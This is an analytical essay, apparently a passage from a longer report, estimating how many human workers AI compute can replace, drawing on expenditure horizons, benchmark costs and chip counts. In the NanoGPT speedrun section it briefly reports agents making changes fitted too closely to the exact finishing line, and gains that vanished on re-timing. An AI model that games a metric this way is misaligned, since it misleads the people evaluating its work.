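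Ord's concern still applies to tasks well beyond a model's horizon, where most attempts fail. If each attempt costs 3% of a person's pay and the agent succeeds one time in fifty, each completed task costs 150% of that pay. The cost of successful runs leaves out the failed attempts, so an analyst can't assume that the ratio from shorter tasks still holds.

It is less clear whether the ratio at the frontier has stayed flat since March 2026. On the benchmark by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks and cost $30,581 to run, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 and cost about $5,200. The five extra solutions therefore cost roughly $5,000 each, about the price of 42 hours of human work at $120 an hour. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long tasks on ordinary computer programs, also finds that token costs rise steeply as agents get closer to completing everything.

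Neither benchmark shows that longer work costs more per human hour. The costs that Li and colleagues report include no caching discount, and almost all of Astra's cost is for input tokens. If 95% of that input came from the cache and the rest were billed at the cache-write price, the cost per solved task would fall from $838 to about $140. At $838, the agent is cheaper than a person only on tasks that would take the person more than seven hours. At $140, that threshold falls to about 70 minutes. Li and colleagues didn't time people on the tasks, so the agent could cost either more or less than a person.

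The missing human times also make it hard to interpret the rising costs within a run. Solutions in the third hour cost $708, about eight times the $90 for those in the first. The cost per human hour is the same if the tasks solved late would also take a person eight times as long. If they would take only twice as long, the cost per human hour is four times as high, and a fixed budget pays for the equivalent of a quarter as many workers on those tasks.

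## What happens when an agent is given a larger budget

Whoever runs the agent chooses c, the compute per attempt, although the counting formula treats it as a fixed number. A company can stop an agent after a few minutes or let it work for days. More time usually improves the result, though each extra dollar of compute tends to improve it less than the one before. The amount of human work a dollar of compute replaces therefore depends on how much the company spends on each task.

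On a graph of results against spending, an agent's curve typically rises steeply and then flattens. Ord's saturation point is one way to mark where it has flattened. A person's curve rises more slowly at first but keeps rising for longer. The curves cross at some budget. The agent gets better results for the money below that budget, and the person does above it.

Wijk and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 on the machine-learning research problems in RE-Bench. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. An hour of agent time therefore achieved more than an hour of expert time on a short budget, but less on a long one. Agents were also far cheaper per hour, so the experts would have overtaken them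 later if both sides had received the same money instead of the same time.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed using the crossing point as a measure of ability. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. If s_A(x) and s_H(x) are again the scores of the agent and the person with a budget of x, METR's review of capability measures defines it as

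expenditure horizon = sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

This is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the person. The budget covers experiments as well as wages or tokens.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Recent progress has come in many small steps, which makes it possible to estimate what each step costs.

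To draw the human curve, the researchers interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records with a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI model that read the code changes for every record estimated 10 hours per 1%. Its total for the six interview records was 37% below the contributors' estimate, so the researchers scaled its overall figure up to 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which they rounded to $2,500.

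This price is uncertain. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24-hour average for records in the interviews. The price also depends on how much easy progress remains. Before the 19th record, when contributors mostly brought in known techniques, a 1% speedup cost about $200.

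METR then ran six models as agents, starting from the 78th record, set in March 2026. Each agent had 32 H100s for its experiments and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes will see some fast times even if none of the changes helps. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the programs again. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

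The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made the program about 1.5% and 1% faster. At $2,500 per 1%, a person would have needed about $3,750 to match Opus 4.8, less than half the $10,000 cost of a full run. The contest's maintainer would have rejected some of the changes as too closely fitted to the exact finishing line. The acceptable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

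The horizons depend heavily on the estimated price of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR expects the speedup at the crossing point to be more stable than the horizon. For Opus 4.8, this is true at the higher prices for human progress. Raising the price from $2,500 to $10,000 increases the horizon more than fourfold, but the speedup only from about 1.3% to 1.4%. At $1,000, however, the speedup falls to 0.12%, so the agents' advantage almost disappears if human progress is cheaper than the researchers estimated.

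Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. They used the same kind of chips that run AI models, so leaving them out would distort a count of workers. If experiments account for 80% of an agent's computing, an analyst who counts only tokens will set c five times too low and so count five times too many workers. METR thinks its harness ran more experiments than necessary, but doubts that a more efficient one would have raised the horizons or the maximum speedup much. The agents' curves had largely flattened, so the same small gains would have come earlier.

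The test covers only one problem, and the developers may have trained their models on it. METR could not start the test much earlier in the contest, because in trial runs from a 2024 record the models appeared to use later records they had seen in training. The expenditure horizon also doesn't measure how much agents help people who work with them. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people sped up a different training program using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. An agent that soon gets stuck on its own may still save a researcher a lot of time.

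Newer models have also gone further on their own. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest limited to the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the model during training. The agents started from a score of 3,290, and the human result was 2,600 (lower is better). Fable 5 reached 3,010 within a day and 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human result. Opus 4.8 closed 39% in three days.

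Fable 5 gained 280 points on the first day and 284 over the next seven to eight days. Its returns diminished, but it was still improving long after the first day. These results can't be converted into expenditure horizons because they are each model's best and because Prime Intellect compares them with a human score instead of the cost of human work.

### Why a second run doesn't double the gain

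If an agent can do more than a person with $1,000, it might seem that a company could run it twice and get twice the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this fails by comparing a problem to an apple tree. Each apple is a possible improvement. A person can reach all of them, while a robot picks faster for the money but can reach only the lower ones. The share of apples left on the tree is

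λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find the remaining apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and the agent can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose that the agent can reach 30% of the apples and that r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1 per $1,000. The table compares an agent and a person who each start on a full tree.

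| Budget | Picked by the agent | Picked by the person | Human spending that would match the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3% | 1% | $290 |
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% | $2,100 |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% | $3,000 |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% | $3,490 |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% | $3,570 |

The agent completes 19% of the tasks with its first $1,000 but only another 7% with its second, because most of the easy ones are done. Beyond the expenditure horizon of about $3,400, the agent has almost no tasks left that it can complete, while the person still has most of the hard ones left to do.

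This greatly affects the number of workers. Suppose the company spends its $1 million a day on such an agent, and people again earn $120 an hour.

| How the company spends the $1 million | Human work replaced | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 on each of 1,000 problems | $2.1 million | 2,190 |
| $10,000 on each of 100 problems | $357,000 | 370 |
| All of it on one problem | $3,570 | Fewer than 4 |

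An analyst can add up human-equivalents measured at a small budget when the agents work on separate problems, but not when they all work on the same one. If the analyst tests the agent with $1,000 per problem and reports 2,190 workers, the figure is right for a company with a thousand such problems, but it would be badly wrong for a company that wants to use the same agents on one difficult problem, such as making its next AI model cheaper to train.

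The company should also stop the agent before it reaches the expenditure horizon. In the example, once the agent has spent about $1,350, another dollar achieves more if it is spent on human work. By then the agent has done work that would have cost about $2,510 in human labour, so switching to people at that point saves about $1,160. Continuing to $3,400 would eliminate the saving.

In the apple-picking model, earlier human work on a problem doesn't change how an agent compares with a person, because people pick high and low apples at the same rate. Earlier work by agents does change the comparison, because agents remove only low apples. The 78th NanoGPT record already included some improvements made by AI, so the agents' horizons may have been longer on a program that only people had worked on. A new AI model that can reach higher branches lets the company make rapid progress with little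 compute again, until it has picked all the apples it can reach.

The agents' curves in the NanoGPT test had roughly the shape the model predicts, but the model is too simple to forecast how much a given agent can do. It assumes that one discovery doesn't lead to others, and that people don't use agents to help them with the high apples. Cunningham and Shetty also have only a rough estimate of the agents' reach. In one passage they say that agents in March 2026 could contribute the equivalent of about a week of professional work to an optimisation problem, and in another they say about a month.

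### How newer models use larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limits on five benchmarks for six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts they learned whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
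| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Software tasks gained little partly because their limits were already high. HealthBench scores barely rose even though the limit there was low, possibly because more thinking doesn't help a model that lacks the medical knowledge, or because the grading missed any improvement.

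Agents often stop before they reach their token limit, so a tenfold higher limit doesn't make c ten times as high. On FrontierMath, only about 5% of attempts used all 10 million tokens allowed. Most of the others ended because the agent had found the answer or kept submitting the same answer. An analyst should therefore set c from the tokens agents actually use.

Extra attempts also helped more when agents got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more than once raised the success rate by 25 points when agents learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. Even the 9-point gain is too high an estimate for most paid work, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, whereas an employer without an answer key would still have to pick the right one.

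Newer models generally improved more with large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving and solved problems more consistently.

Newer models also gained less from dividing a budget among several attempts. On average, ten short attempts solved more tasks than one long attempt using the same total tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. But on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt, though this comparison used only 12 problems. If the pattern holds more widely, a company that stops its agents early and starts again will complete fewer tasks with the newest models than its chips allow.

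Larger budgets made a bigger difference in cybersecurity. *More compute, more capability*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, a sevenfold gain for a 20-fold increase in the limit. But a limit isn't what a typical run uses, as Redwood pointed out in its reply to Ord, so these figures don't show that each token did only about a third as much human work.

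AISI also found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. That minimum rose in proportion to human task time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Agents thus complete at least as much human work per token on long tasks as on short ones, which supports Greenblatt's view that they can use more tokens on larger tasks without reducing the number of workers. However, the minimum leaves out failed attempts and less efficient agents, both of which raise the number of tokens used on long tasks.

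It is less clear how far extra spending can raise performance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that, for models from every period it covers, performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to do equally well. A company that uses a smaller model to save money may therefore have a higher c on difficult tasks.

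If the best results require very large budgets, there could be relatively few copies of the first AI systems to match top experts. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* illustrates this with a developer that has $15 million worth of compute an hour. If top experts cost $300 an hour and the AI costs ten times as much for the same work, the developer could run the equivalent of 5,000 experts at any moment. Since AI can work about four times as many hours as a person, this is equivalent to 20,000 human workers, compared with the several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's estimate.

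The shortage might not last. In the same example, if efficiency improved 50-fold in a year, the 20,000 AI workers would become a million. The developer might also get more done by using less compute on each task, unless the work required the very best results.

### When agents beat people at every budget

If an agent beats people at every budget, the two curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. Even when the curves do cross, the horizon is unstable if their slopes are similar, because a small error in either curve moves the crossing point a long way. Pass-or-fail comparisons with a human score also become less useful, since every good model passes.

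METR's review identifies one comparison with people that still works, the ratio of what a person and an agent would each have to spend to reach the same score:

human-relative cost = (human spending needed to reach the score) / (agent spending needed to reach it)

Suppose a future agent can achieve a 1% NanoGPT speedup for $500, while a person still needs $2,500. The ratio of human cost to agent cost is 5, so each dollar spent on the agent replaces five dollars of human work. Analysts can therefore still count workers by completed tasks after agents have overtaken people, but they have to state which speedup they used, because the ratio may be 5 for a 1% speedup and 50 for a 10% speedup.

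The method can't give a number of workers when no person could reach the agent's score for any realistic amount of money, because there is no human task time to put into the formula. Researchers can still compare agents by how much each spends to reach a given score. They can also measure how much an agent's results improve with each extra dollar, or estimate an elasticity, the percentage improvement from spending 1% more. Economists use elasticities to describe the returns to human research, but an elasticity can't be read as a number of workers.

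## From a stock of chips to a number of workers

Two published counts apply task data to real stocks of chips. Epoch AI's count from October 2025 covers OpenAI, and caseymilkweed's *Compute as People* covers the whole world. Both use a single rate of compute per hour of human work, regardless of the task's length or the budget, so they describe what the chips could do on software tasks like METR's.

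### Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had access to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. About 44%, or 480,000, were running models, and the rest were for training and experiments. Epoch AI then made two estimates of OpenAI's daily token output.

One estimate starts from the hardware. Chips rarely reach their peak speed when they run a language model, so Epoch AI assumed they run at 5% to 30% of it, which gives about 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The other estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at its recent growth rate would have reached about 4 billion by September. If a message averages 4,000 tokens, and other companies' software that uses OpenAI's models adds a quarter to that, the total is 20 trillion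 tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI then used METR's tasks to convert tokens into workers, dividing the daily tokens by the number GPT-5 would use to do a person's eight-hour day of work.

| Step | Fewest workers | Most workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per hour of human work | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Tokens per eight-hour day | 8 million | 800,000 |
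| Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day | 2.4 million | 24 million |

At $10 per million output tokens, GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 for an hour of debugging that might earn a software engineer $50 to $100. The cost ratio is therefore 1% to 20%.

The published estimate of 7 million workers combines the task data with the count of 80 million based on the speed of human thought. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median of 7 million implies about 340,000 tokens per hour of human work, which is near the middle of the METR range and more than ten times the roughly 30,000 tokens in an hour of human thought. The task data therefore seem to determine the middle of the estimate, while the thinking-speed figure mostly raises its upper end.

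The brain-based count for the same hardware was about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI called this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but by the numbers in the post, 7 million and 100,000, the gap is about 70-fold. Part of the gap comes from working hours. The brains in the calculation run all day, so 100,000 of them would do as much work as 300,000 people on eight-hour days, which narrows the gap to a little over 20-fold.

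Epoch AI's calculation covers only tasks that AI can already do, and it counts tokens from failed attempts as if they led to finished work. On METR's original curve, GPT-5 succeeded on about two thirds of one-hour tasks. If failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones, the task-based range falls from 2.4–24 million workers to 1.6–16 million.

Request length may cause a larger error. The usage estimate describes people chatting with ChatGPT, but agents' requests are much longer. In Epoch AI's later model of Nvidia's newest chips, increasing the input from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens per request cuts output by 70%. If OpenAI's chips behaved the same way, the range before any correction for failures would fall to 0.7–7 million workers. With 128,000 input tokens per request, it would fall to 60,000–600,000. Epoch AI mentioned in a note to the original post that long conversations would lower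 the chips' output, but didn't adjust for it.

OpenAI's chips could have done the work of 7 million workers in 2025 if they had been used for other tasks, but most of the tokens went to answering ChatGPT's users. Epoch AI noted that 7 million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but about a hundredth of the world's working population. It is also several hundred times the roughly 10,000 people employed at the leading AI companies, so the effect could be much larger if those companies used their agents for AI research.

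### A count for the whole world

caseymilkweed measured compute in dollars. In METR's results, about $80 of spending on tokens seemed to do 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 for each hour. This was half the price of renting an H100 for an hour from Amazon's cloud service, hence the post's rate of half an hour on an H100 for each hour of expert labour. Nvidia's chips in use at the end of 2024 came to about 4 million H100-equivalents. Running all of them on such tasks would do 8 million hours of human work every hour.

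The post compared these 8 million with about a billion knowledge workers and concluded that the world had enough chips to replace around 1% of them. But chips can run 24 hours a day, so they could do 192 million hours of work daily, as much as 24 million people working eight-hour days. The post's inputs therefore imply a share of 2.4%.

The rental price matters more than this correction. Amazon's price in the post works out to about $12 an hour, far more than large AI companies pay. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while its fleet grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If the fleet grew at a steady rate, that comes to roughly $2 an hour per H100-equivalent.

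| Price of an H100-hour | Chip-hours per hour of human work | Workers from 4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 0.5 | 24 million |
| $3 | 2 | 6 million |
| $2 | 3 | 4 million |

Correcting only the rental price therefore cuts the estimate to a sixth. Accounting for the seller's margin would raise it. If only half of the $6 pays for chips, the last row becomes 8 million workers. However, the dollar figure is based on successful runs, so a 50% success rate would halve the number of workers.

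The stock of chips has grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold. At $2 an hour, and with no correction for margins or failures, each chip does the work of one person, so the running chips would amount to 12 to 16 million workers.

caseymilkweed expected inference to become at least ten times cheaper every year, which would raise the share of knowledge workers that the chips could replace to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. Prices have in fact fallen that fast for a fixed level of ability. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by Roodman and Emberson that the cost fell about 13-fold a year over the past three years. However, much knowledge work was beyond the models of 2025 at any price. Companies use newer models for longer and harder tasks, and in Redwood's analysis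 of METR's data, the cost ratio near each model's horizon stayed roughly flat. The forecast therefore applies to the tasks that AI could already do in 2025. It doesn't follow that the chips of 2027 could do all knowledge work.

### Agent-workdays inside OpenAI

A company that uses its own agents could count their work directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, however much work it completes, so the figure doesn't mean that each researcher has the help of three more. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure into 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day and reports that this includes time used by subagents. An agent that waits an hour for three subagents to finish could therefore add four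 hours to the total.

How much human work an agent-workday represents depends on what the agent is doing. If agents work three times as fast as people and OpenAI's researchers accept 60% of the results, 3.1 agent-workdays represent the work of 5.6 people. But OpenAI lists monitoring training runs among the uses that grew most in 2026. An agent that watches a run for ten hours may save a researcher only an hour of checking. At that speed and the same acceptance rate, 3.1 agent-workdays represent about a fifth of one person's work.

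OpenAI's spending figures allow a rough task-based estimate. Its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the API prices it charges outside customers. Epoch AI calculated that $300 a day, the limit for some of Apple's engineers, would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 in typical agent work. At that rate, $600 buys about 10 million tokens. If an hour of human work takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens, the METR range, the median researcher's agents would do 10 to 100 hours of work a day, as much as 1 to 12 people, before allowing for failures.

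Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day. By the same arithmetic, each would have the output of at least 15 people, and possibly well over 100. One researcher probably could not direct and check that much work. More likely, many of those tokens go to attempts nobody uses, or to work OpenAI would never have paid a person to do.

Over the six months to July, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI didn't report how long the interventions took, so an analyst can't tell how much of the researchers' time to subtract from the agents' work. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the ones whose outcome was unclear. The times a person would take were also estimates.

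Agent use is growing far faster than any plausible measure of research output. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures researchers' usage by its value at API prices. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI linked this to the use of its coding agent but noted that its available compute had also grown significantly, so the increase can't all be credited to agents. It doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these measures suggest, because the steps that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort. People still set priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

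Epoch AI has made a much larger count of running time. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of memory chips to estimate the number of AI processors that manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied it by the number of agents each processor can run at once. Agents using the most capable models would run for as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees work. On the same hardware, agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, would match the hours of 8 billion employees. A task-based count could reverse this ranking, because it would exclude the hours agents spend on work they can't finish.

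### How much more the chips can do

Both the number of chips and the amount of agent work each can do have grown quickly since Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI researcher Li compares the 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing power. The capacity to run agents per H100-equivalent therefore rose by more than three quarters.

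Raw computing power is a poor guide to agent work because, in long conversations, a chip often spends more time fetching stored data from memory than calculating. The index behind the 4.6-fold figure, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), therefore also compares chips by their memory and by how well they exchange data with each other. The newest systems have improved most in these areas. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200 on AA-AgentPerf. That is the manufacturer's best case, and it is measured per unit of power, so it doesn't mean that each H100-equivalent does 20 times as much work.

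If OpenAI's capacity had grown in step with the world's, scaling Epoch AI's task-based range by the growth in raw computing power would give 6 to 62 million workers a year later, and scaling it by the growth in agent capacity would give 11 to 110 million. Neither calculation corrects for failures or for the original estimate's reliance on chat-length requests.

At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates, Google DeepMind used 1.58 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. With OpenAI's 1.74 million, the five used about 6.1 million, less than half of what was running worldwide. Companies have grown at different rates, and Anthropic has expanded quickly since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter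 of 2026. That would rent about 1.7 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents at $2.00 to $2.60 an hour each.

### An illustrative count for late 2026

The calculation below applies the task-based method to OpenAI in December 2026. It is an illustration, because several inputs are guesses. It also assumes that OpenAI runs all its inference chips at full load, day and night, on software tasks like METR's, although the chips also serve about a billion users.

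OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the price of chip time rose by about 30% this year, which would raise OpenAI's rate from about $2 to $2.60 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that price, $50 billion pays for an average of 2.2 million H100-equivalents over the year. With steady growth from 1.74 million, the fleet would reach about 2.7 million by December. If OpenAI still pays $2, the fleet would reach about 4.4 million by then. If the fleet quadrupled, as it did in 2025, it would reach 7 million. As in 2025, half of the chips are assumed to run models.

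The number of tokens each chip generates comes from Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's newest chips running Kimi K2.6. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's supply, or 8 million H100-equivalents. Dividing their total output by 8 million gives 750 tokens a second per H100-equivalent when requests have 25,000 input tokens, and about 60 when they have 128,000. The median request in SemiAnalysis's recorded coding sessions was longer than 128,000 tokens, but most of its text would come from a cache, and Epoch AI's model leaves out caching. The middle value of 200 tokens a second is a guess that allows for both the longer requests and the caching.

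OpenAI's best models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5's output tokens are priced at 7.5 times Kimi's. If half of OpenAI's price is margin and Kimi is sold at cost, a GPT-5.5 token takes nearly four times as much chip time as a Kimi token. The low column assumes four times Kimi's chip time per token, and the high column assumes the same chip time as Kimi.

The calculation keeps the range Epoch AI used for GPT-5's tokens per hour of human work. Newer models often need fewer tokens for the same task, but companies also give them harder tasks. The success rate ranges from 50%, the rate for tasks at an agent's 50% horizon, to 80%. Failed attempts use as many tokens as successful ones.

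The number of workers is

(chips × tokens per second × 86,400 × success rate) / (relative chip time × tokens per human hour × 8)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. "Low" and "high" refer to the number of workers that the input produces. The last column shows what happens when one input takes its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Workers if only this input changes |
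|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference chips (H100-equivalents) | 1.35 million | 2.2 million | 3.5 million | 3.2 to 8.2 million |
| Output tokens per second per chip | 60 | 200 | 750 | 1.5 to 19 million |
| Chip time per token, relative to Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 to 10 million |
| Output tokens per hour of human work | 1 million | 300,000 | 100,000 | 1.5 to 15 million |
| Success rate | 50% | 65% | 80% | 4.0 to 6.3 million |
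| **Workers** | **110,000** | **5.1 million** | **227 million** | |

With the middle values, the chips generate 19 trillion tokens a day. That total happens to match Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, but generating it here takes more than four times as many chips because the requests are longer and the model may be larger. The result is 5.1 million workers, fewer than Epoch AI's 7 million partly because this count subtracts failures.

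The output of each chip contributes most to the spread, with a 12.5-fold difference between its low and high values. It depends mainly on how long the agents' conversations are and how much of the text comes from a cache. The low and high values for tokens per hour of human work differ tenfold. Uncertainty about how many chips OpenAI has, which gets much of the attention in public estimates, changes the result by a factor of only 2.6. The success rate matters least, but only because the calculation includes only tasks the agent completes at least half the time.

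The full range is too wide to be a realistic forecast, since reaching either end would require every input to be at its extreme at once. If the five errors are independent, they partly cancel. Combining the ranges on a logarithmic scale, by adding the squares of their widths and taking the square root, gives about 0.75 million to 35 million workers. The true range is likely somewhat wider, because the errors probably aren't fully independent. Tasks that require more tokens from the agent also tend to produce longer conversations, and both reduce the count.

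Prices offer a rough check on these values. With the middle values, an attempt at an hour of human work takes 50 minutes of chip time. At $2 an hour, that costs about $1.70, or $3.30 at retail if half the price is margin. This is close to 3% of a $120 wage, the ratio Redwood found for successful runs. With the low values, the same attempt takes over 18 hours of chip time and would cost $74 at retail. Since half the attempts fail, an hour of completed work would cost $148, more than the person's $120 wage. OpenAI's chips may do some work that inefficiently, but customers would have little reason to buy much of it. With the high values, an attempt costs 15 cents, less than the roughly 40 cents that Claude Opus 5.5 cost on software issues expected to take a person more than an hour, although some of those issues may take several hours.

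The count also depends on which people the AI is compared with, and none of the five inputs covers that choice. The human task times come mostly from METR's contractors. If the 5- to 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers held for all the work in the count, the middle estimate of 5.1 million newly hired contractors would be equivalent to about 290,000 to 1 million established staff.

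## How much of a job the counted tasks cover

Even if OpenAI's chips can complete as many hours of software tasks a day as 5.1 million people, an employer who had them would not necessarily get as much done as one who hired that many people. It is easy to equate the two without noticing. Kahn (2026), for instance, reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its researchers do, although the agent-workdays behind that figure measure only running time.

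The conclusion depends on four premises. The counted tasks must be typical of the job, and a result that passes the grader must be good enough for an employer to use. The analyst must be able to add up hours spent on different kinds of task, and no other part of the job can limit how much gets done. Epoch AI didn't draw this conclusion from its own count, because people can do many tasks that AI can't do, however much compute it uses.

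### How typical the tasks are

METR points out that most jobs don't consist of self-contained tasks like those in its test suites. They usually involve dealing with other people, and no program can tell whether the work went well. Even within those suites, METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public benchmarks for agents, some of them made by Mercor, with the 18,797 job tasks in O*NET, a database of American occupations. The benchmarks cover 924 of those tasks, or about 5%.

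| Job family | Occupations covered |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Science | 15 of 60 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |
| All 22 families | 208 of 923 |

The map records the tasks on which people have tested agents, whether or not the agents succeeded, and it leaves out benchmarks that models have already largely solved. Agents might do well on many of the other 17,873 tasks, but an analyst has no measured success rate or compute per attempt with which to count workers for them.

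AI companies' internal records show how agents perform on work that wasn't designed as a test. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents now complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. GPT-5's original METR curve gives the same success rate for a task of 2 hours 50 minutes, near the middle of that range. OpenAI's agents of late 2026 therefore do about as well on the company's own research as GPT-5, a model from August 2025, did on METR's tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, and people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

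The gap looks much larger at a higher success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used scores on an index of many benchmarks to extrapolate METR's time horizons to recent models, then compared the results with the companies' own data. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

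Naam responds to the objections that the index may be a poor basis for the extrapolation, that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's, and that some of the workplace tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could account for much of the 33-fold gap. Test designers try to remove them, but an employee may ask an agent for something that no colleague could do either. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it may manage only when the tasks are very short. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon less, because the agent would need to complete only 59% of the others. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of an 80% standard.

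### From a passing score to usable work

A program that scores code usually checks only whether the code passes the tests. A colleague would also check whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. This helps explain why agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole. If a reviewer would reject half of the results that pass the tests, excluding those results halves N.

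In November 2026, METR added tasks that depend mainly on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can be just good enough to pass and still not be useful to METR. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such judgment tasks to remain hard to establish.

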